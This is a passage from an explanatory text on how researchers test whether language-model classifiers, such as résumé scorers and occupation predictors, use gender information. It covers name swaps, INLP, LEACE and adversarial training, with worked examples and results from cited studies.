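To test whether an existing model's predictions depend on the gender information in its hidden states, a researcher has to change that information, keep the model fixed and measure how the output changes. One way is to swap names, pronouns and titles in the text, and the other is to erase gender from the hidden states. A successful probe doesn't show this dependence, and neither does masking words and retraining a scorer, which shows that a fairer model is possible.

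### Encoded but not used

Suppose a text vector has only two units. The first, h₁, reflects how well a candidate's experience fits the job. The second, h₂, is 1 for women and −1 for men. A scorer computes:

score = 0.7h₁ + 0·h₂

Gender can be predicted perfectly from h₂ with a probe, but changing h₂ never changes the score because its weight is 0. If the weight were −0.05, a woman would score 0.1 lower than an equally suitable man. Probing can't distinguish these two scorers, because the probe doesn't use the scorer's weights and would be equally accurate for both.

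Researchers train the probe after the model, so the model's own task plays no part in the probe's result. Belinkov (2021) describes this disconnect as a main limitation of probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network on an equally large sample in which tense varied, then probed both for tense on other sentences. They did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states:

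| Property probed | Accuracy, property varied in training | Accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of the information about tense came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, accuracy was 63.8% when tense varied and 63.1% when it didn't. The second figure is still above the 50% expected from guessing, although representing tense never helped that network with its task.

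The researchers also built an artificial task with strings of "a" and "b", in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks.

None of these networks was BERT or RoBERTa, but Orgad and colleagues' work shows a similar separation for gender in RoBERTa. Even with the model frozen, the gaps between women and men depended heavily on how the output layer was trained.

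Models do sometimes use the information that a probe finds, but not always, so each model needs its own test. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. But in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that high probe accuracy did not mean that a model used the property for its predictions.

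### Swapping names, pronouns and titles

A swap test compares a model's outputs for two versions of the same text:

effect = f(male version) − f(female version)

Here f is a score or the probability of one occupation. With dropout off, only the edits can cause a difference. Averaging the effect over many texts gives the bias measure that Isley and colleagues used for master's applications.

Consider two invented biographies:

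- "Ms Laura Reed is licensed in Ohio. She chairs the local Women in Accounting group, and her husband runs a bakery."
- "Mr Daniel Reed is licensed in Ohio. He chairs the local Women in Accounting group, and his husband runs a bakery."

Suppose a biased scorer gives them 0.62 and 0.66. The effect is 0.04, so the scorer's output depends on the name, title or pronouns. The table adds two more edits. All the scores are invented.

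| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 |
| Name, title and pronouns swapped | 0.66 |
| "Husband" also changed to "wife" | 0.68 |
| "Women in Accounting" also changed to "accounting" | 0.70 |

The standard swap measures only half of the total effect of 0.08, because two proxies still indicate a woman. An effect of zero would therefore show only that the predictions don't depend on the swapped words.

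The second biography is also unusual, because few men chair groups for women in accounting and swapping only the pronouns has turned a woman with a husband into a man with a husband. Some of the 0.04 may reflect these rare combinations rather than gender. Automatic rewriting can also make texts less natural. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used GPT-4 to rewrite real prompts in styles more common among women or men. Annotators rated the rewritten prompts 3.84 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.37 for real prompts.

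A swap test is more informative if it also includes replacing a woman's name with another woman's name, which shows how much the output changes when the name changes but its gender does not. Reporting each occupation separately also helps, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If the male version raises the probability of "surgeon" by 0.10 for surgeons and lowers the probability of "nurse" by 0.10 for nurses, the average effect on the correct occupation can be zero even though gender affects every biography.

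### Two recent studies of names

Two studies of larger language models swapped names and reached opposite results.

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used biographies from *Bias in Bios* without names or pronouns, 135 of women and 135 of men for each of the 28 occupations. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked four open models to predict the occupation, which took about 3.55 million prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, differences in predictions between names could not come from differences in the experience described.

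Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians, who are mostly women, more often when the name was more feminine (a correlation of 0.68). For pastors, who are mostly men, the correlation was −0.55. These correlations measure how consistently the results follow the gender of the name, not how large the differences are. In one biography of a pastor who writes devotional books for sports fans, the model predicted "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

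The study also illustrates the weaknesses of swapping. One dietitian's biography mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". With the names Duc and Hunter, the model predicted "personal trainer" instead of "dietitian". It may have associated men with personal training, but the unusual combination of a man's name and pregnancy may also have affected the prediction.

An and colleagues then measured how feminine each name's vector was inside the model, and how closely this tracked the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, this internal measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the bias in Llama's predictions and 0.76 with the bias in Mistral-7B's. But it missed some biased occupations, such as nurse and journalist, and flagged some unbiased ones, such as physician and accountant, so measuring gender in the vectors is not a reliable substitute for measuring the outputs.

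In work reported in August 2026, Van Koevering and Field asked models to write emails, job applications and resignation letters and to sign off with a common female or male name. The name's gender did not significantly affect the length or complexity of the responses, yet a linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B could identify it with 71.7% accuracy at the best layer. Prompts written with more hedges, tag questions and words such as "we" did lead to simpler and less formal text, and a probe distinguished these prompts from those in the other style with 98.8% accuracy.

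The paper concludes that the network encodes the gender of the name but does not use it to generate text. The evidence is weaker than that, because the probe was trained on Llama and the sign-off results appear to come from GPT-4. Finding gender information in Llama does not show that GPT-4 encodes it and ignores it. The researchers did intervene on Llama's hidden states, replacing those for one prompt with those for its rewritten counterpart, but only to test writing style.

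The two tasks also differ. An and colleagues asked the models to judge the person named in the text, which is closer to résumé screening, whereas in the other study the name was only a signature.

### Erasing gender with repeated projections

Swapping words leaves many proxies in place. Erasure instead targets whatever gender information a classifier can find in the hidden states, including information that comes from proxies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works as follows:

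1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the hidden states. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of each hidden state that lies along w, using h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w. For example, if w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then h′ = (1, −1). Now w·h′ = 0, so the classifier has nothing left to work with.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It may still predict gender from other directions, so remove its direction too.
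4. Repeat until a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the commoner gender.
5. Combine the steps into one projection and apply it to new texts.

Each round removes at most one dimension for a two-valued attribute. On *Bias in Bios*, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to erase gender from the first token's 768-dimensional vector in a frozen BERT. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than an ordinary average does, fell from 18.4 points to 9.5.

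The smaller gap suggests that gender information contributed to the unequal predictions. But the projection removed up to 39% of the dimensions, so some of the change may have nothing to do with gender.

INLP also removes only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. In a separate experiment on word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still distinguished words with male and female associations with 85.0% accuracy. If a model has more nonlinear layers after the point of erasure, unchanged predictions don't prove that it makes no use of gender.

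### Erasing gender in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that removing one carefully chosen direction is enough to erase linear information about a two-valued attribute. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the average vector the same for women and men.

This works because the average of a linear score depends only on the average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average for both. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower log loss, or any other convex loss, than a predictor that ignores the vector. They also prove the converse, that the average vectors must be equal if no linear predictor can do better.

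Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and the units are uncorrelated, P picks out the direction related to gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a two-valued attribute, the formula simplifies to:

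r(h) = h − c·bᵀ(h − μ) / (bᵀc)

The vector c holds each unit's covariance with gender and points from the men's average to the women's. The vector b holds the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts gender from h. LEACE therefore estimates gender from all the units, then subtracts a multiple of c proportional to that estimate.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two units. The first, h₁, is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to gender. The second, h₂, is the sum of h₁ and gender, which is also coded as 1 or −1. Here c = (0, 1) and b = (−1, 1), so the estimate of gender is h₂ − h₁, which is exactly right. Subtracting this estimate from h₂ leaves h₁ in both units.

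| Person | Original vector | Second unit set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, h₁ = 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, h₁ = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, h₁ = −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, h₁ = −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods hide gender, but setting the second unit to zero causes a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE changes less because it keeps the part of h₂ that came from h₁.

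The guarantee covers average scores and convex losses, but not every decision based on a linear score. Suppose a unit is 0 for all men, 1 for three quarters of women and −3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression gains nothing from the unit. Yet classifying everyone above 0.5 as a woman is right for all men and 75% of women, or 87.5% of people if the genders are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that equal averages do not guarantee a chance-level AUC, and in this example the AUC is 75%.

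Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on *Bias in Bios* with a frozen BERT. The table compares their results with those for INLP.

| Measure | INLP, before | INLP, after | LEACE, before | LEACE, after | LEACE, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation accuracy | 80.9% | 75.2% | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Root-mean-square gap | 18.4 points | 9.5 points | 19.8 points | 8.4 points | 15.8 points |
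| Correlation of gap with share of women | 0.883 | 0.470 | 0.867 | 0.392 | not given |

The paper doesn't make clear which classifier produced the 77.3% result, but its separate mention of refitting suggests that it was the original occupation classifier. If so, the fall from 19.8 to 8.4 points is the relevant test of that classifier, because only the vectors changed. The refitted classifier instead shows what a new output layer can do with the erased vectors.

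What we can learn from the test also depends on the layer where we remove gender information. In Peña and colleagues' résumé scorers, the text affects the score only through a linear function of the last 20 numbers. Applying LEACE to those numbers necessarily makes the text's average contribution equal for women and men, so the size of the change gives us no information beyond the original difference.

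Erasing gender from an earlier layer tests more of the model, but later layers can recover gender from tokens that the researcher left unchanged. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in order. It erases the property from the first layer's states, passes the changed states to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues through the remaining layers. Fitting all the erasers on the original model could fail because changing one layer also changes the states in the layers above.

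### Comparing with random directions

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, erases a property from a network's hidden states and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Almost any change to the hidden states makes predictions worse, so the method includes a control that removes as many randomly chosen directions as the erasure removes.

As an invented example, suppose removing 300 gender directions changes the predicted occupation for 9% of biographies, and removing 300 random directions changes it for 6%. Only the difference of three percentage points is evidence that the gender directions matter more to the prediction than random ones. A researcher should repeat the control with many random sets, because one set may happen to contain an important direction.

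Belrose and colleagues repeated the original experiment, which erased part-of-speech information from BERT, and found that the result depended on the erasure method. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions and had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. A study that used only INLP could therefore have identified the wrong layer as the most important.

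The random control cannot detect all unnecessary damage. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 with no erasure, 0.69 after random erasure, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after an older method called spectral attribute removal. LEACE and the older method remove the same number of directions, and both hide parts of speech from linear classifiers. The older method raised the loss much more, so it must also have removed other useful information. The random control could not reveal this because it was the same for both methods.

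Removing a random direction is a very weak control for gender, because LEACE removes only one direction to erase gender. Removing one random direction out of 768 will usually have almost no effect, so nearly any meaningful direction would look important by comparison. A stricter control would erase another attribute that is as strongly correlated with occupation as gender is.

### When gender and occupation overlap

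Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise the main objection to erasure tests. A gender classifier can rely on features that merely correlate with gender, such as those that encode nursing. Removing the classifier's direction then also removes information about occupation, so a fall in performance doesn't prove that the model used gender. Belrose and colleagues credit them with showing, in theory and in experiments, that INLP causes needless "collateral damage" to useful parts of the vectors.

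The earlier example of 1,000 nurses (900 women) and 1,000 surgeons (100 women) shows that the same problem can affect LEACE. Suppose h₁ is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and h₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men. An occupation classifier predicts "nurse" whenever h₁ is above zero and does not use h₂.

Most nurses are women, so h₁ has a covariance of 0.8 with gender, which makes c = (0.8, 1). LEACE replaces h₁ with h₁ − 0.8h₂ and sets h₂ to zero.

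| Group | Average h₁, before | Average h₁, after | Correctly classified, before | Correctly classified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 female nurses | 1 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 65.5% |
| 100 male nurses | 1 | 1.8 | 97.7% | nearly 100% |
| 100 female surgeons | −1 | −1.8 | 97.7% | nearly 100% |
| 900 male surgeons | −1 | −0.2 | 97.7% | 65.5% |

The erasure lowers overall accuracy from 97.7% to 69.0% and creates a 34-point gap between female and male nurses where there was none. The classifier's weight on gender was zero, but a researcher might conclude from these results that it had relied heavily on gender. A random-direction control in a larger model would not reveal the mistake, since few random directions are closely related to occupation.

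INLP would do even more damage here. After it removes h₂, the next classifier can still predict gender from h₁ with 88% accuracy, so INLP would remove h₁ as well, leaving no information about occupation.

The overlap is much smaller in *Bias in Bios*, which may be why LEACE reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy by only two points. But the drop alone doesn't show how much the classifier relied on gender and how much occupation information the erasure removed.

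Unchanged predictions are easier to interpret. If a classifier performs just as well after erasure, it didn't need the linear gender information or anything else the erasure removed. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about suppressing a property during training. If the model keeps its accuracy, it doesn't need the property, but a drop in accuracy doesn't establish whether it does.

### Keeping occupation while erasing gender

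One reply to the objection is to damage the vectors less. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared only after it had already hidden gender from these classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that repeated projection also shortens the vectors at each step and eventually reduces them to zero.

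Using fewer projections does not solve the problem in the example of nurses and surgeons, because LEACE already uses only one. The best remedy in this case is to fit the eraser on texts with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The covariance between h₁ and gender is then zero, so LEACE removes h₂ and leaves h₁ unchanged. The classifier's accuracy stays at 97.7%, which correctly shows that the classifier did not use gender.

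The balanced test would still detect a classifier that uses gender. Suppose another classifier predicts "nurse" whenever h₁ + 0.5h₂ is above zero. It recognises 99.9% of female nurses but only 84.1% of male ones. After balanced erasure, it recognises 97.7% of both.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a related method, INLP. In each round they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, so it could not succeed by recognising occupations. This may explain why the gap was 9.5 points after INLP and 15.8 after LEACE with a refitted classifier. LEACE equalised the averages for all women and all men, but differences within an occupation could remain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies had different baselines and removed very different numbers of directions.

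*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, published in November 2026, draws the same distinction between erasing an attribute across the whole dataset and erasing it within each class of the task. Erasure within classes leaves some gender information behind, since occupation still predicts gender. This makes it less suited to hiding gender completely, but better suited to testing whether a model uses gender beyond what occupation reveals.

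Another method, SPLINCE, tries to protect the task directly. It removes the covariance between the vectors and the protected attribute while preserving their covariance with the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) sets out the two conditions, which for gender and occupation are:

P·c_gender = 0 and P·c_occupation = c_occupation

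P is the matrix that transforms the vectors, and each c is the vectors' covariance with one of the labels. Preserving this covariance does not always preserve predictions. If the eraser for the nurses and surgeons is fitted on the unbalanced data, these conditions turn h₁ into 2.78 × (h₁ − 0.8h₂). This is the LEACE result multiplied by a positive number, so every prediction is the same as with LEACE and accuracy is still 69.0%. With 768 units, SPLINCE has more freedom and may do better, but balancing the texts first still makes sense.

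In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) instead separated factual gender, such as that given by "she", from the stereotypes attached to words such as "nurse". They found the dimensions of BERT's vectors related to each, then removed those related to stereotypes unless they mattered more for factual gender.

One study measured how much a noun shifted BERT's preference between male and female pronouns. Filtering only the top layer of BERT-base reduced the mean squared shift by 63% for gender-neutral professions and by 39% for nouns that state a gender, so the filter was only partly selective. The study tested pronoun prediction rather than occupation prediction, but the same approach could help show whether an occupation model depends on a person's stated gender or on stereotypes about the work described.

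## Removing gender from hidden states and probing again

An eraser changes a model's hidden states after training. Developers can instead penalize the model for representing gender during training, usually through adversarial training, in which part of the model learns to make a gender classifier fail. This method has produced fairer shortlists, but gender often remains in the hidden states even when that classifier can no longer predict it.

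### How adversarial training works

An adversarial résumé scorer has a shared layer with two outputs. One output predicts the candidate's score. The other is a gender classifier, known as the adversary. They have different goals:

Adversary: minimise L_gender

Shared layer and score output: minimise L_score − λ·L_gender

L_score is the error of the predicted scores, L_gender is the adversary's log loss, and λ sets the weight given to gender removal. Because of the minus sign, the shared layer's loss falls as the adversary's loss rises.

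Most versions train everything together with gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. One update works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of biographies through the shared layer, then compute both outputs and their losses.
2. Adjust the adversary's weights to make it better at predicting gender.
3. Send the gradient of the gender loss back towards the shared layer, but multiply it by −λ on the way.
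4. Add the gradient of the score loss, and adjust the shared layer by the sum.
5. Adjust the score output to predict scores better.

Suppose a unit in the shared layer has the value h = 0.5 for a woman, and the adversary computes P(woman) = σ(2h) = 0.73. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to h is −0.54, so raising h would make her gender easier to predict. Suppose the score loss also has a negative gradient, −0.20, because a clearer gender signal helps fit biased target scores. Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient, multiplies it by λ, and adds it to the score gradient. With λ = 1, the total is −0.20 + 0.54 = 0.34, and the update lowers h. With λ = 0.1, the total is −0.20 + 0.054 = −0.146, and h still rises. A small λ may therefore only slow the learning of gender.

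Reversal can also fail because the adversary's loss is highest when it gives the wrong gender a high probability. A hidden state that makes it classify every woman as a man and every man as a woman still reveals gender perfectly. Peña and colleagues adapted a method called "learning not to learn", which tries to reduce the mutual information between gender and the hidden state. It rewards the shared layer for making the adversary uncertain, with the highest reward when the adversary gives each gender a probability of 50%.

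### Fairer shortlists from biased scores

Peña and colleagues attached an adversary with 20 hidden units to the 300-unit layer of their scorers, with λ = 0.1, and trained the scorers on the biased scores. The table compares them with the same scorers without an adversary.

| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Women on shortlist of 500 | 30.6% → 45.8% | 33.0% → 45.4% |
| Divergence between men's and women's scores | 0.310 → 0.042 | 0.339 → 0.049 |
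| Recall, women | 54.8% → 79.6% | 56.0% → 76.6% |
| Recall, men | 87.6% → 86.4% | 83.6% → 83.4% |
| Recall, all | 71.2% → 83.0% | 69.8% → 80.0% |

Women's recall rose by more than 20 points, with almost no loss in men's. The ratios of women to men, 0.845 and 0.831, also pass the four-fifths threshold. Some bias probably remains, because both shares of women are slightly further below 50% than would usually happen by chance. Masking words and retraining had brought the shares closer to 50%.

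The adversarial scorers had higher overall recall than the scorers trained on blind scores, which reached 78.2% with BERT and 75.2% with RoBERTa. With BERT, the adversarial scorer found 199 of the deserving women, as many as the scorer trained on blind scores, and 24 more of the deserving men. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender made the scorer rely more on other features. That could explain its advantage over the biased scorer, but it is a weaker explanation for its advantage over the scorer trained on blind scores, because gender would have been little help in predicting those scores. The adversary may have reduced overfitting, or the difference may depend on the random starting weights, since each result comes from a single trained scorer.

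The map of the 300-unit layer, which the paper shows only for BERT, suggests that plenty of gender information remained after adversarial training. The points clustered by sector, as they had after training on blind scores, but women and men still occupied separate areas within each cluster. A new probe could probably use this separation to predict gender, but Peña and colleagues did not train one on this layer. BERT itself was frozen, so its output is unchanged, and anyone with access to it can extract as much gender information as before.

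Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested gradient reversal on the same dataset and got more varied results. Their adversary received a hidden state that combined the text with the competencies. They tuned λ together with the other settings instead of fixing it.

| Encoder and texts | Recall gap, no adversary | Recall gap, adversary | Women in top 100, no adversary | Women in top 100, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
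| RoBERTa, original | 54.5 points | 21.2 points | 23 | 40 |
| BERT, original | 52.6 points | 48.6 points | 21 | 26 |
| RoBERTa, scrubbed | 12.9 points | 25.0 points | 42 | 39 |
| BERT, scrubbed | 15.0 points | 23.2 points | 42 | 43 |

The 48.6 points for BERT may be a misprint, since the recall figures in the same table (93.9% for men and 49.0% for women) give a gap of 44.9. Either way, the adversary helped RoBERTa far more than BERT on the original texts. With the adversary, the RoBERTa scorer found 17 more of the deserving women and as many deserving men as before.

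On scrubbed texts, the gap narrowed for five of the nine encoders and widened for four, including BERT and RoBERTa. With BERT, the scorer identified five more deserving men but only one more deserving woman, so the gap widened even though recall fell for neither group. Each gap has a standard error of about eight points, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

Scrubbing alone produced smaller gaps than adversarial training alone in both BERT and RoBERTa. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but should not replace it.

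It is unclear how much of the improvement on the original texts came from removing gender. The models with an adversary also matched the biased scores more closely, with the average error falling from 0.058 to 0.047 for RoBERTa and from 0.039 to 0.034 for BERT. Gender helps predict those scores, so removing it should have made the fit worse, other things being equal. But the researchers tuned the learning rate, layer sizes and other settings separately for models with and without an adversary, which may explain part of the change. They also did not train new gender probes on the adversarial models.

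### Why a failing adversary proves little

An adversary's chance-level accuracy shows only that one classifier, with its current weights, cannot predict gender from a layer that was trained to make that classifier fail.

Suppose one unit is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the adversary has learned to predict "woman" when the unit is positive. The reversed gradient pushes the women's values down and the men's up until the signs have swapped and the adversary is wrong about everyone. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the shared layer swaps the signs back. Over many updates, the adversary's average accuracy could be close to 50%, yet at almost any moment a researcher could freeze the layer, train a new classifier and predict gender perfectly.

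Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the problem in 2018 with recurrent networks for tweets. In one experiment, the adversary's accuracy in predicting race fell to 49.0% after 50 passes over the data. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets. It was 56.0% accurate on the tweets they had used to evaluate the adversary. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers in all four experiments, where guessing gives 50%.

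| Main task | Attribute | Network trained without adversary | Network trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Before adversarial training, a probe could predict gender 10.1 points better than guessing. The training removed only 1.6 of those points, although the adversary was right only about half the time. Elazar and Goldberg then tried stronger adversaries, with hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. These helped somewhat, but none fully removed the attributes. With λ above 5, the network could no longer learn its main task.

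Results from a new classifier can also be misleading. In *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues repeated the work on mention detection and found that the new classifier did poorly on new samples of tweets and on other kinds of text. It had apparently relied on patterns specific to the original sample. The gender data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the training and test sets both included tweets by the same person, the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising individual users.

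This criticism may not apply to every attribute. For race and sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg also tried 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. But the race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so race may be easier than gender to recognise in new texts.

### Probing again with more than one kind of probe

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts the units of a hidden layer into two groups during training. The model makes its predictions from one group, and training reduces that group's statistical dependence on the protected attribute. The other group can hold the information about that attribute.

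They tested the method on face photographs, using a frozen CLIP image encoder and four prediction tasks, such as whether a person is smiling. A linear probe on the units used for prediction identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%. A probe with two hidden layers of 256 units reached 89% to 97%, so someone who ran only the linear probe could have wrongly concluded that gender was nearly gone.

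Information that only a nonlinear probe can find still matters if the model has nonlinear layers above it. In another experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues predicted whether annotators had rated a face as attractive. Without their method, the shares of women and men predicted to be attractive differed by about 53 percentage points. The method reduced the difference to 18.3 points with a linear output layer and 23.1 points with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear layer may have used some of the remaining gender information, but the results vary enough between seeds that this is only weak evidence.

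These findings lead to a simple rule. After any attempt to remove gender, including linear methods such as LEACE, researchers should always train new probes of more than one kind and evaluate them on held-out data. For a résumé scorer, that means:

- discarding the adversary and freezing the rest of the model
- training at least one linear and one nonlinear probe, on texts that were not used to train the scorer or the adversary
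- testing the probes on texts about other people, ideally including some from another source
- running the same probes on a scorer trained without an adversary, to see how much the removal achieved

The nonlinear probe needs plenty of texts, and even if both probes fail, some gender information may remain.

### When extractability and fairness diverge

A model's predictions can become fairer while gender becomes easier to extract. Shkabrii and colleagues compared several fairness methods on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Without any of them, the model predicted high earnings for women and men at rates that differed by 19.4 points. Adversarial training reduced the difference to 6.1 points, but the balanced accuracy of a linear gender probe rose from 71.7% to 80.0%. The adversary may have received the model's prediction instead of a hidden state,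 as it does in some versions of adversarial training, in which case training would do little to remove gender information from the earlier layers.

A nonlinear probe had a balanced accuracy between 78.5% and 80.6% on all nine models in this comparison, but the difference between women and men in predicted high earnings ranged from 0.7 to 19.4 points. A researcher could not have used the probe's accuracy to tell which model's predictions differed most between women and men. Similarly, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that debiasing sometimes made gender easier to extract from a language model while making its outputs less biased.

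Removing gender from a model's input can also make its outcomes worse. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained recurrent networks on GloVe word vectors to predict occupations from *Bias in Bios*, and tried two ways of removing gender from the vectors. The standard method finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from neutral words such as "nurse" but leaves it in words that state a gender. The strong method removes it from every word, so "he" and "she" have the same vector.

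| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average true-positive-rate gap | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gender words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Standard cleaning | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong cleaning | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The standard method increased the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each word's vector points along the gender direction. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components vary so much that they obscure the clear signal from words such as "she". Removing the neutral words' components therefore makes it easier for the network to identify the subject's gender.

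The gender probe's results moved in the same direction as the gap in all three comparisons with the original vectors. Probing the trained network would therefore have revealed the problem, while testing only the word vectors would have suggested an improvement. This is a reason to probe the trained model that makes the predictions as well as the cleaned representation.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had similarly argued that such methods mostly hide gender bias in word vectors instead of removing it. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found the same when they used three methods to debias BERT-large before fine-tuning it. Two common bias measures gave conflicting results about which methods worked, and a classifier could still detect substantial gender information in the vectors. None of the methods, used alone, consistently reduced bias after fine-tuning, including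 fine-tuning on occupation prediction.

### Equal shares and different qualifications

Isley and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if removal works perfectly. If a representation R is statistically independent of gender G, every decision based only on R is independent of gender too. For any admissions rule, therefore:

P(G = woman | admitted) = P(G = woman)

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for 200 places, and the 200 best-qualified applicants are 120 women and 80 men. A rule based on R would on average admit 100 women and 100 men, regardless of qualifications, so it would reject at least 20 of the best-qualified women on average. Isley and colleagues add that removing gender in this way might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

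Making hidden states fully independent of gender can also make occupations much harder to predict. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. If the hidden states contain no gender information, a classifier must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon, which implies that the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 90% − 10% = 80%. The groups are the same size, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A developer who wants to keep occupation information should therefore not expect a gender probe to fall to 50% accuracy on unbalanced data.

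This conflict is milder on Adult. The share of high earners is 19.8 points higher among men than among women. Seven existing fairness methods brought the predicted shares closer together, but all seven widened the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners, from 9.3 points without any fairness method to between 21.8 and 34.2 points. FairSplit avoided this, with a gap of 8.2 points.

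The problem can't be detected with FairCVdb, because its blind scores were designed to give women and men equal merit. A nearly equal shortlist is the right result for this dataset but may not be for a real applicant pool. So the fairer shortlists that Peña and colleagues obtained don't show how adversarial training would perform where qualifications differ by gender.

Isley and colleagues compared several remedies on their master's applications, with injected bias against women. They did not test adversarial training, but they consider it closely related to orthogonalisation, which makes every number in the text vector uncorrelated with gender.

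| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalisation | Removes each number's correlation with gender | Admitted a lower-scoring class than the expert criteria did |
| Redaction | Rewrites documents in gender-neutral terms | Gender AUC was still 81.3% |
| Marginalisation | Averages the scores of the male and female versions of an application | Admitted far fewer women than the expert criteria did |
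| Expert criteria | Replaces text vectors with scores on 396 relevant features | Takes considerable time and expertise |

Marginalisation is guaranteed to pass a swap test, yet it treated women unfairly. Before any bias was injected, the ordinary model slightly favoured women, which probably made up for relevant qualifications missing from the text vectors. Averaging removed this advantage without adding the missing qualifications, so the model undervalued women.

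Of the 396 features based on expert criteria, 335 come from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. They include grades in particular subjects, years of work in each sector and the strength of a recommendation. They predict gender poorly (an AUC of 61.7%), and swapping gender cues had almost no effect on the predicted scores. At every level of injected bias, using these features produced the most gender-balanced admitted class and the one with the highest true scores.

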